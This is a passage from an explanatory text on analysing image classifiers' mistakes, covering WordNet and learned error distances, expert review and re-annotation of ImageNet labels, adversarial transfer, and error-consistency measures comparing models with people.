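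The choice of tree also affected accuracy. In a version with slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 35.1% on renditions with WordNet, but only 32.4% with a tree learned from the features of MnasNet, a small network. This suggests that the arrangement of the classes matters, although a randomly shuffled tree would have been a clearer control. The published results give only accuracy, so they don't show whether the mistakes moved closer to the true classes, as the explanation requires.

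A second experiment did include wrong taxonomies. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, so the researchers could add a class's ancestors in the taxonomy to its description, as in "dalmatian, which is a type of dog, which is a type of animal". The table shows the accuracy of one CLIP model.

| Description of each class | ImageNet | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
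|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 58.9% | 37.9% | 66.7% | 29.4% | 39.4% |
| Correct ancestors, with "which is a type of" | 62.6% | 41.9% | 68.5% | 31.9% | 43.1% |
| Wrong ancestors, with the same wording | 48.3% | 32.9% | 55.7% | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Correct ancestors, as a plain list | 38.1% | 21.9% | 43.8% | 22.3% | 14.8% |

Correct ancestors raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, but accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3.7 points, about as much as on the new data, so the better descriptions seem to help recognition in general. They may also clear up ambiguous names such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. The wording had a larger effect than the taxonomy, since a plain list of correct ancestors did worse than a sentence with wrong ones. The two experiments show that information about related classes can improve accuracy, but they only weakly support the claim that models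 whose mistakes are closer to the correct class do better on new data.

### Taxonomies learned from networks

Shi and colleagues also tested class hierarchies built from the models' own features instead of WordNet. They averaged a model's features over the pictures of each ImageNet class, then grouped the classes with K-means clustering, which puts similar items into a chosen number of groups. They repeated the clustering with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 groups. Two classes are close if they still share a group when the groups are small. The researchers built one hierarchy from each of the 75 models and used each hierarchy to measure the mistakes of all 75.

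The table gives Pearson correlations with accuracy on the new data, ignoring the sign. Squaring them gives values comparable to the R² above.

| New data | WordNet distance | Learned distance, average | Learned distance, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.582 | 0.815 | 0.721–0.863 |
| Sketches | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.715–0.829 |
| Renditions | 0.883 | 0.712 | 0.646–0.780 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.662 | 0.577–0.717 |
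| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.930 | 0.890–0.952 |

The hierarchies learned from networks' features all gave useful predictions, so the result does not depend on WordNet's exact structure. But even the best of them did worse on each of the four harder sets than WordNet, which people built from the meanings of words.

The similarities between classes in a network's features also change during training. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) found that networks first learn to separate WordNet's broad groups and only later the specific classes. Early in training, the distances between classes in the features resemble those in WordNet. In the final phase, the features lose most of the information about which classes are related. A hierarchy learned from a network may therefore depend on how long that network was trained.

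### Where networks and WordNet disagree

*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) compared two measures of similarity between classes in eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The first measured how similar the classes' lists of weights were in the final layer. The second came from the confusion matrix. In networks where classes with similar weights shared more specific WordNet ancestors, more of the confusions were between classes with similar weights. However, the average depth of those ancestors varied little across the networks, from about 7.1 to 7.6 levels below the top of WordNet.

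Depth is also an uneven scale. The seventh level is "animal" for a golden retriever, 11 levels above the breed, but "reef" for a coral reef, one level above the class. The distance formula above avoids this problem by counting classes.

The exceptions are more informative because they show that classes can look alike or appear together without being related in meaning. One network treated coral reefs as similar to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, and to boletes, mushrooms that grow in clumps as corals do. Another linked toucans with green mambas, perhaps because both have green markings and live in similar places. WordNet puts each of these pairs far apart. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations of the pictures.

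### Objects on other objects' backgrounds

The main experiment by Bersch and colleagues gives a clearer contrast between WordNet and learned distances, but it doesn't measure the distance of mistakes. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. They varied the distance between the classes of the pasted and erased objects. A hen pasted in place of another bird is a close match, and a television in the same place is a distant one. They made 953,862 such pictures and recorded how often each of 35 models recognised the pasted object.

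To measure distance, they averaged the class similarities in the final-layer weights of ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, by an average of 14.5 percentage points between the 25 closest classes and the 25 most distant. When they sorted the same pictures by the number of steps between the classes in WordNet, accuracy first fell, then rose again for the most distant classes.

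The first result could be circular, since the distance was computed from classifiers and then tested on classifiers. But accuracy also fell by 13.3 points in 21 models from families that had not contributed to the distance. It fell by 12.0 points when the distance came from three networks that had learned their features without ImageNet labels, although the researchers used those labels to train a final layer for each. The decline is an average, and on 76 of the 260 backgrounds accuracy tended to rise with distance, more often in human settings than in nature scenes.

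The U-shaped curve shows that steps in WordNet poorly predict how much an unfamiliar background disturbs recognition. It doesn't refute WordNet as a measure of mistakes, because the experiment did not vary the distance between the true class and the model's answer. The learned distance measures more than visual likeness. When Bersch and colleagues compared classes by how closely their example pictures matched, the curve was U-shaped again. The steady decline appeared with distances taken from layers trained to tell the classes apart. The researchers have not tested whether those distances match people's judgements of similarity.

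### What a near miss means

A near miss in WordNet is a wrong answer that is close in meaning to the true class. Classes with related meanings often look alike, which is why networks learn the broad groups early. But a near miss does not show that the model confused two similar shapes, because the background may have led it to the right group. A distant mistake can also have an obvious visual cause, as with the boletes and the reef.

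A near miss can also be dangerous, as with the poisonous and edible plants in the previous section. Learned hierarchies reflect how networks separate the classes, not the consequences of a wrong answer, so measuring harm still requires a cost matrix.

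## Expert review of the mistakes left on ImageNet

Cost matrices, confusion matrices and LCA distances all rely on the test labels being correct. If an image is mislabeled, a prediction counted as a mistake may be right. People have to look at the images to find out, and the best models now make few enough mistakes on ImageNet that people can review them all.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the ImageNet mistakes of ViT-3B, a vision transformer with about three billion parameters and an ordinary accuracy of 89.5%. They used 20,000 validation pictures for which Shankar and colleagues had recorded several valid classes each in 2020, after checking the predictions of about 70 models. Multi-label accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches any of a picture's valid classes. ViT-3B scored 96.3% by this measure, leaving 676 apparent mistakes.

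### How the panel judged them

The five researchers formed the panel themselves instead of using crowd workers, because non-experts find the remaining cases too hard. The researchers admit that they are not specialists in dogs or other animals either. They used a labelling guide, the other validation pictures of each class, and image searches. In one case, the model had correctly answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The panel confirmed the answer by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding photographs of its taxis with the same car model and number plate design.

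For 221 of the 676 pictures, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had checked it. All five panellists reviewed each of these, discussed those on which they disagreed, and then voted. In 140 cases they found that the answer was right or the label was wrong. A second review, covering the remaining pictures out of the 676, removed another 158 from the list of mistakes. Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 (44%) were therefore correct, unclear or the result of a faulty label. The other 378 were still counted as mistakes, and multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%.

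The panel then rated the severity of each remaining mistake. A major mistake is obviously wrong to a person who understands the classes, such as calling pieces of dough a "jigsaw puzzle". A minor mistake is subtler, such as calling a kuvasz a "Great Pyrenees", which is also a large white dog. Of the 378 remaining mistakes, 155 (about 41%) were major. These made up 23% of the original 676 and less than 1% of the pictures tested.

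The panel also sorted the mistakes by type and repeated the exercise for Greedy Soups, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 90.9%.

| Type of mistake | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the model confuses two similar classes | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Outside the vocabulary: the object has no ImageNet class, and the model picks a similar one | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that is not there | 13.8% | 12.9% |
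| Non-prototypical: the object is an unusual example of its class | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Share rated major, across all types | 40.7% | 35.7% |

The differences between the two models are not statistically significant. The last two types make up only 21.7% of ViT-3B's mistakes, so the first two types, in which the answer resembles something in the picture, must account for nearly half of its major mistakes or more. Even a tolerant reviewer can therefore judge a near miss to be plainly wrong.

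The finding about faulty labels also held elsewhere. Of 198 new answers from Greedy Soups, 92 were correct or had a problematic label. The same was true of 47 of 100 apparent mistakes that the panel sampled from ImageNet-V2.

### A test set of 68 major mistakes

To build a test on which a perfect score should be possible, Vasudevan and colleagues ran three more models on the 155 images where ViT-3B had made major mistakes. The 68 images on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake became ImageNet-M. They also added any valid classes that no model had yet predicted, so that a future model would not be marked wrong for a correct answer.

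ViT-3B scores 0 out of 68 because the set contains only pictures it got wrong. The other three models used in the selection got 9, 19 and 24 right. Most of the older models, going back to AlexNet from 2012, got between 10 and 25 right, and the best of the newer ones got 42. AlexNet is far weaker than ViT-3B, so these scores partly reflect which models the researchers used to choose the pictures. The set is more useful as a short list of pictures to inspect than as a way to rank models.

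### Why one cell can fill for different reasons

A confusion matrix shows how many errors fall in each cell but not what caused them. The examples below come from the panel's review and from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024).

| Reason | Label | Answer counted as wrong | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | African elephant | Tusker | An African elephant, which has tusks |
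| Several objects | Ox | Barn | An ox, a barn and a fence |
| Wrong label | Bee | Fly | A bee-fly, which is a kind of fly |
| Fine-grained difficulty | French horn | Cornet | A French horn |
| Object without a class | Coral reef | Rock beauty | Two butterflyfish at a reef |
| Unusual example | Whistle | Perfume | An untypical whistle |
| Reliance on background | Ski mask | Ski | A ski mask and the Alps, but no skis |
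| Real failure | Dough | Jigsaw puzzle | Pieces of dough |

In the first three rows, the model's answer is right. The confusion between coral reef and rock beauty is also less puzzling than it was in the previous section, where one network treated the two as similar. In this picture the model apparently classified the fish, and the rock beauty is the closest fish among ImageNet's classes.

Many of these problems come from how ImageNet was made. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of a class, then asked crowd workers which of the resulting pictures contained it. The workers never saw the other classes, so a worker who sees a missile and the question "is this a projectile?" will say yes, without knowing that "missile" is a separate class. Most people also cannot tell apart ImageNet's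 24 breeds of terrier.

Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators examine 10,000 validation pictures and found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of them. Models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on the rest, but the gap almost disappeared when naming any object in the picture counted as correct. For nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, the ImageNet label did not match what people considered the main object.

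When two classes overlap, the scoring rule needs to account for which one was predicted and which one is the label. "Tusker" is a correct answer for an African elephant, but "African elephant" may be wrong for a picture labelled "tusker", which could show a boar. Other pairs, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are interchangeable, but treating every overlapping pair this way would hide some real mistakes.

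A model can also learn from its training labels to give answers that an ordinary accuracy test counts as wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation pictures that also appear in the training set under a different label. They could check the training label against the list of valid classes for 331 of these pictures, and 219 of those labels were valid.

Large clusters of confusions are rare once a model is this accurate. The panel counted 481 confusions between classes (a picture with several valid labels counts once for each label), and most pairs of classes occurred only once or twice. The two most common pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, occurred five times each. Cleaning up a few pairs of classes would therefore remove only a small part of the mistakes.

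### Sorting the errors of 962 models

A panel cannot review hundreds of models, so Peychev and colleagues automated the sorting. Their program checks each error against the possible explanations in order of severity and stops at the first that fits:

1. The predicted class means the same as the label or includes it.
2. The predicted class is one of the picture's other valid classes.
3. The predicted class and a valid class belong to the same one of 161 hand-made groups of similar classes.
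4. The ten most similar training pictures include one from the predicted class's group, and a vision-language model finds that the best name for the object is not an ImageNet class.
5. The panel of Vasudevan and colleagues had marked the picture as an unusual example.
6. The predicted class and a valid class often appear together in other pictures.

The program counts anything left over as an unexplained model failure. Steps 1 and 2 remove answers that were not really wrong, so unless stated otherwise, the shares below are shares of the errors that remain after these two steps.

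As accuracy rises, unexplained failures make up a smaller share of errors, so their number falls faster than the total number of errors. For artefacts (man-made objects), the decline becomes about three times as steep once multi-label accuracy passes roughly 93%, or ordinary accuracy passes roughly 80%. For the best models, the program explains up to 85% of the remaining errors, and up to 95% of all errors under ordinary accuracy.

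The mix of errors differs between living things and artefacts. Confusions within a group of similar classes account for up to 88% of errors on living things and up to 50% on artefacts. The share of errors caused by spurious correlations is roughly constant for living things, but for artefacts it rises with accuracy, to as much as 15%. Errors on artefacts outside the vocabulary also make up a larger share in more accurate models, even though their number drops quickly above 93% multi-label accuracy.

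Peychev and colleagues compared the program with the panel on ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. The program left 62 unexplained, and its category matched the panel's for 231 of the other 316 (73.1%). But 192 of those matches were fine-grained errors. Of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only 7 in that category, and it added 24 that the panel had explained in other ways. The trend for fine-grained errors is therefore much better supported than the one for spurious correlations.

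An explained error can also be serious. The panel rated it a major mistake when ViT-3B called a hammer a shovel. The model probably did so because the hammer stood upright outdoors, as shovels do in the most similar training pictures. Yet under the program's scheme, a spurious correlation like this is less severe than an unexplained failure. The falling share of unexplained failures therefore shows that errors become easier to explain, but doesn't establish that they become less serious.

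### The 2026 re-annotation

The panel looked only at answers that the test had marked wrong, so its corrections could do little except raise the score. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed pictures where every model's answer matched a wrong label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) closed this gap by annotating all 50,000 validation pictures again. Seven trained annotators studied the classes in related groups, then drew a box around each prominent object and labelled it. They could consult several models' suggestions.

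The reviewers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet class. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research to find. A reverse image search traced a picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, so the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

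The published counts add up to 12% only if the wrong labels include the 1,886 pictures with no ImageNet class. Another 4,150 pictures (8.3%) had a valid class, but their original label was a different one. On these pictures, a model scores a point on the ordinary test if it repeats the wrong label. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report imply that EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, did so on at least a third of them. It had trained on ImageNet labels collected in the same way as the test labels, so it could learn the same labelling mistakes. Its accuracy hardly changed under the new labels (91.33% to 91.38%), while the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

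The top models also score lower with the new labels than they did on earlier multi-label tests. On the 20,000 pictures from which the panel drew the mistakes it reviewed, EVA-02 scores 96.3% with the 2020 labels and 91.2% with the new ones. Volkov and colleagues suggest that their stricter definitions may exclude labels that earlier reviewers accepted. The earlier reviewers also built their lists by judging models' answers one at a time, which may have made them more lenient. The new labels are not final either. Like the earlier reviewers, the 2026 annotators were not specialists, and a second round of checking was still under way at publication.

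Errors of this kind probably affect the test sets in the previous sections too. For ImageNet and each derived set, Volkov and colleagues took the pictures on which two dissimilar models agreed and measured how often the label differed from the models' answer. They attribute any excess over ImageNet's rate to wrong labels, and estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A and 2,861 of the 50,889 sketches are mislabelled. The true numbers could be lower, because the method assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on hard pictures, such as those in ImageNet-A, than on ordinary ones.

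### Pictures that belong to no class

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (September 2026) examined the 2,597 pictures that the re-annotation had left without a class. This count is higher than the 1,886 above because most of the pictures were marked "uncertain" and only 474 "no ImageNet-1k class". Two annotators judged each picture separately, using a description from GPT-5.4, reverse image searches and the most similar ImageNet classes. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree on a verdict.

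| Verdict | All 2,597 pictures | The 474 marked as having no class |
|---|---|---|
| Outside ImageNet's classes | 655 | 205 |
| Contains an ImageNet class after all | 962 | 197 |
| Ambiguous | 980 | 72 |

The 655 pictures cover 522 classes that ImageNet lacks. One, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The 655 pictures make up 1.3% of the validation set, or 3.3% if the ambiguous pictures are included, so the earlier estimate of 3.8% was probably somewhat high. Even when the first annotators had positively marked a picture as having no ImageNet class, the second check confirmed this only 43% of the time.

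A classifier that must choose from the 1,000 classes cannot classify these pictures correctly. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested separate detectors that could flag such pictures and found none reliable. When they set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, the best one accepted 51% of the 655. The same model accepted only 6% when it had the names of the 522 missing classes to compare against. So it could tell that most of these objects fell outside the 1,000 classes, but only with names that a user would rarely know in advance.

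### Where adversarial pictures land

Similar classes also affect how researchers judge attacks on classifiers. An adversarial picture transfers if it was made to fool one model and also fools another. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started from 19,025 validation pictures that seven models all classified correctly. Two standard attacks produced 289,244 adversarial pictures that transferred. For 71% of these, the second model's wrong answer was already among its top five predictions for the unaltered picture, and for 60% it was among the top three.

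The top five includes the correct class, so it contains only four of the 999 wrong classes, yet 71% of the wrong answers fell into those four. An even spread would have put 0.4% there. Many wrong answers also stayed within the same kind of animal. Of the adversarial pictures made from dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were assigned to another class in that group. The group is large, but an even spread would have put only 13% there. For birds, the figures are 71.4% and about 6%.

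Attack studies usually count every wrong answer as a success. Suppose one attack changes 100 answers from "laptop" to "notebook computer", and another changes 100 from "laptop" to "hamster". Both have the same success rate, but the first only replaces one name with another for the same thing, so people acting on the answer would do the same as before. Counting these changes as full successes overstates the damage and can make a defence that prevents only them look useful.

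Flips between synonyms should therefore count as zero. Two breeds of dog are different classes, so a flip between them is an error, and how much it should count depends on the use. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown breed for another should carry the same weight as misreading a road sign and causing a crash. The 71% figure doesn't show that attacks are harmless, because it describes which wrong classes result when the attacker accepts any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would choose a harmful one, although such attacks succeed much less often when transferred to another model.

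### Checks before blaming the model

Suppose 30 pictures labelled "desk" receive the answer "desktop computer". Before a team retrains the model to fix this, it should check the following:

- **Synonyms and overlaps.** The team merges interchangeable classes, accepts broader classes in one direction only, and counts the cell again. This does not help with desks and computers, but it could empty a cell for "laptop" and "notebook computer".
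- **The labels.** People who know both classes label the pictures without being told which answer came from the model. They also label a sample of pictures that the model got "right", because a review of mistakes alone can only raise the score. If experts still disagree, as doctors often do over a diagnosis, there may be no single true class to score against.
- **Everything in the picture.** If a computer stands on the desk, both answers are valid. If the main object has no class at all, the picture belongs in a test of whether the model can decline to answer.
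- **The training data.** The team looks up the most similar training pictures and their labels. If desks with computers on them carry the label "desktop computer" there, the model has learned what it was taught, and the remedy is to correct those labels.
- **The background.** The team erases the surroundings or replaces them, as Bersch and colleagues did. If the answer "desktop computer" disappears along with the monitor and keyboard, the model was relying on them.

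Errors caused by the background or the training data are still errors in the system people use. A mislabelled test picture needs only a new label, but a car that misidentifies a pedestrian because of the scenery is dangerous whatever the cause. Once the errors are confirmed, the team can weight them with a cost matrix and start with the most serious kind, which may have occurred in only one picture.

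## Comparing the mistakes of models with those of people

The panel in the previous section judged models' mistakes one at a time. Other researchers collect people's answers to the same pictures and test whether models and people get the same ones wrong. Comparing accuracy doesn't show this, since two systems can each be right 80% of the time and fail on entirely different pictures. Most of this research uses error consistency, a measure that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*.

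### Failing on the same pictures

Error consistency ignores which class a system chose and records only whether each answer was right. Two systems agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they agree by chance on this share of the pictures:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), a common measure of agreement between raters, applied to these right-or-wrong records:

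κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems with 80% accuracy would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If this happens on 84% of pictures instead, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On 1,000 pictures, each system makes 200 errors, and they share 120 of them, compared with 40 expected by chance. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a negative κ means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

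*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two systems are equally accurate, κ works like a copying rate. For example, κ would be 0.5 if one system copied the other's result on half of the pictures and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

When the accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a person 75%. Even if the person also gets every picture wrong that the model does, κ is only 0.27. If the model makes no mistakes, κ is always 0. A model can therefore score as less human-like just because it is more accurate.

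A high κ doesn't prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce identical output by different steps. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### Giving the same wrong answer

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems with almost the same accuracy, where one labels bears as cats and the other labels them as books. If both systems misclassify the same bears, error consistency counts that as full agreement.

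Their alternative, misclassification agreement (MA), uses only the pictures that both systems get wrong:

MA = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of these pictures on which both systems gave the same wrong answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For each class, we multiply the share of one system's answers that went to that class by the same share for the other system, and pₑ is the sum of these products. If the 120 shared errors above come from a task with four classes, both systems spread their wrong answers evenly over the four, and they give the same answer 84 times, then pₒ is 84/120 = 0.70, pₑ is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and MA is 0.6.

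The chance baseline is slightly too low because it includes cases where a system picks the true class, which can't happen on a shared error. With four equally common classes, two systems that choose at random among the three wrong answers agree a third of the time and get an MA of 0.11 instead of 0. With 16 classes, their MA is below 0.01. With two classes, only one wrong answer exists, so MA is uninformative.

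### Comparing whole error distributions

Class-level error similarity (CLES), also from Xu and colleagues, requires only each system's confusion matrix, without a record of individual pictures. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the diagonal of both matrices to zero, so that only errors remain.
2. Add 0.5 to every cell, which stops classes with few errors from giving extreme results, and convert each row into shares.
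3. For each true class, calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two systems' shares. This is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies.
4. Multiply each divergence by the number of errors the two systems made on that class, and add up the results to get a distance D. Then CLES = 1 / (1 + D).

In the four-class example from the first section, classifier A labels every misclassified pedestrian a cyclist, and C labels every one a car. Without the added 0.5s, the divergence for pedestrians is 1 bit between A and C, which is the maximum, and 0.46 bits between A and B, which spreads its errors over all three wrong labels.

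CLES can compare systems tested on different pictures, including old models for which only a published confusion matrix remains. But the weights in step 4 are error counts, not proportions, so doubling the test set roughly doubles D. CLES values are therefore comparable only between test sets of similar size.

None of these measures depends on what the classes mean. MA and CLES distinguish misclassifying a bear as "cat" from misclassifying it as "book", but an evaluator needs a taxonomy or a cost matrix to decide which error is worse.

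### Models resemble each other more than they resemble people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people who sorted altered pictures into 16 classes. The pictures were silhouettes, line drawings, and objects covered in another object's texture. In all three experiments, κ was higher between networks than between people. κ between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the objects covered in another object's texture.

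Xu and colleagues applied all three measures to more varied data in 2025. They used ImageNet-A, two sets of videos of people cooking, and 14 sets of distorted pictures from the modelvshuman collection, which includes answers from both people and models. Pairs of models were again the most similar, followed by pairs of people, and then pairs of one person and one model.

The measures often disagreed about individual pairs. Pairs with high error consistency but low MA came mostly from heavily distorted pictures, on which both systems did badly, while those with low error consistency but high MA came mostly from sets where both were accurate. CLES ranked the pairs much as MA did, so it is a reasonable substitute for MA when individual answers are missing.

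Xu and colleagues also found that, within each dataset, pairs of models with similar errors tended to have similar internal features. They had no such data for people, so this doesn't show that a model with human-like errors processes pictures as people do.

### Better accuracy on unfamiliar distortions

These comparisons mostly involved older models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones on six distortions that rarely appear in web images, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other photographs. Each distortion had five strengths. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers under laboratory conditions, choosing from 16 classes, and 58 models did the same task. The average person was right 47.0% of the time and the best person 55.2%, while the best model reached 67.5%.

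The models' errors had not become more human-like. Li and colleagues report a κ between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another, and note that the range matches earlier results for older models. They suspect that some models succeed by using the background. At the highest strength of one distortion, small image patches cover about 92% of the object, yet certain models still classify some of these images correctly.

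The range is hard to interpret because only one person saw each picture, so there is no κ between people to compare it with. The difference in accuracy also limits κ, which can be at most 0.60 for a model with 67.5% accuracy and a person with 47.0%.

Mixing easy and hard pictures has the opposite effect. Suppose two systems are each right on 95% of the easy pictures and 25% of the hard ones, with independent errors at each level. If half of the pictures are hard, the systems agree on 76.5% of all pictures. Each is right on 60% overall, so the expected agreement by chance is only 52%. This gives a κ of 0.51, even though one system's failure on a hard picture doesn't help predict whether the other fails on it. Li and colleagues compared each model with a single list of all the human answers, so mixing difficulty levels probably raised their κ values.

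### How the comparison changes as pictures get harder

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with this by grouping distorted pictures according to how hard people find them. They used the same 14 sets from modelvshuman and gave each strength of each distortion a difficulty score:

score = (average on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

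The averages use people's accuracy a, converted to ln(a / (1 − a)) so that differences near 100% count for more. A clustering method then sorted the scores into four levels of difficulty. People were only guessing at the hardest level, so the researchers left it out when ranking the models. For the two levels with clear but readable distortion, they averaged each model's error consistency and MA with people, then divided the result by the same figure between people.

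The ranking of their 31 models changed between the two levels. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks and vision-language models were closer to people than vision transformers were, even though the transformers were often more accurate on clear pictures. On harder pictures, the convolutional networks fell behind both other groups, with values near zero for several distortions. A ranking that pools all the pictures would hide this reversal. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

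People also agreed less with each other as the pictures got harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions often create false leads that draw several people to the same wrong answer, while errors under strong distortion depend more on the individual. Both measures are useful. When contrast was strongly reduced, for example, people largely agreed on which pictures they could recognise but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

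### Silhouettes and the newest models

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on perceptual grouping, which is how people combine separate parts into wholes. Only one of their four tasks, recognizing black silhouettes, lets us compare accuracy with κ. It uses 80 pictures in 16 classes, and the human answers come from the same ten-person experiment that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The table shows the people's average and the results for nine of the models.

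| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.172 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Thirty of those had a lower κ than the average pair of people, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded it.

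The title overstates the result. Across all the models, accuracy and κ had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.38, partly because the weakest models also had low κ. The results fit the title better among the 21 commercial models that beat the people. The 12 with accuracy above 80% had an average κ of 0.41, and the other nine averaged 0.47. The limit on κ when accuracies are unequal could explain part of that difference.

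The human accuracy also understates what people can do, because each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds. A model that is human-like on silhouettes may not be human-like on other tasks, since the rank correlations between the four tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

### How many pictures a comparison needs

Eighty pictures are too few to rank the models. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of κ by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a sample of the same size from the test pictures, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 80 pictures would give about 0.45 for two individual observers. Comparing a model with ten people at once reduces the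 noise somewhat, but the gap between 0.589 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.489 for people could easily be due to chance, and Athreya and Malladi describe it as parity.

Klein and colleagues also recalculated the published results for 52 models on modelvshuman. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models. But each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models may not be real. In Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been second best.

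They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per system, with an accuracy of around 75% and no higher than 90%, because highly accurate systems share very few errors. If two systems each fail on 5% of 1,000 pictures and their errors are independent, they share an average of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 errors. Misclassification agreement would then be calculated from only two or three pictures. At 75% accuracy, the same test set gives an average of 62.5 shared errors. At 95% accuracy, a tester would need 40,000 pictures to expect 100 shared errors.

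Small numbers also make it hard to show that two systems fail independently. When 2.5 shared errors are expected, a test set will contain none about 8% of the time. Faulty labels can raise the count. If both systems correctly classify ten mislabelled pictures, that adds ten shared "errors" with identical answers.

### Whether human-like mistakes make a model more trustworthy

In 2025 Xu and colleagues argued that models better aligned with people are "inherently more trustworthy". The 2026 study's explanation is that human-like errors are easier to predict and interpret, and that people accept them more readily because they reflect familiar limits of perception. A driver who knows that fog hides pedestrians will slow down in fog and watch a driver-assistance system more closely. This caution helps if the system also fails in fog, but not if it fails in clear weather because of an unusual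 pattern on a coat.

This is plausible, but both studies measured how similar the errors were. Neither tested whether people can predict a model's errors better, or supervise it more safely, when κ is higher.

A model's errors can also be predictable without resembling people's. GPT-4.1 tended to answer "not complied" on the disputed IFRS pairs, which was very unlike the analysts' answers, but anyone who had seen its confusion matrix could anticipate this. An odd error that testers have documented may be safer than a human-like one that nobody expects in a particular case.

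Human errors can also be dangerous. People confuse poisonous plants with edible ones because they look alike, and a model that makes the same mistake is no safer for being human-like. Rewarding similarity to people could also discourage improvement. Athreya and Malladi point out that when a model correctly identifies a silhouette that most people get wrong, its accuracy rises but its agreement with the most common human answer falls.

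The most serious objection is that a human check catches fewer errors when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose a model and a reviewer each make errors on 5% of cases and answer separately, and a specialist correctly resolves every disagreement. The only errors that remain are those where both give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.5 cases in 1,000. With a κ of 0.5, both are wrong on about 26. If they also tend to choose the same wrong class, most of those errors go unnoticed. A low κ and a low MA are therefore desirable for a system with a human check.

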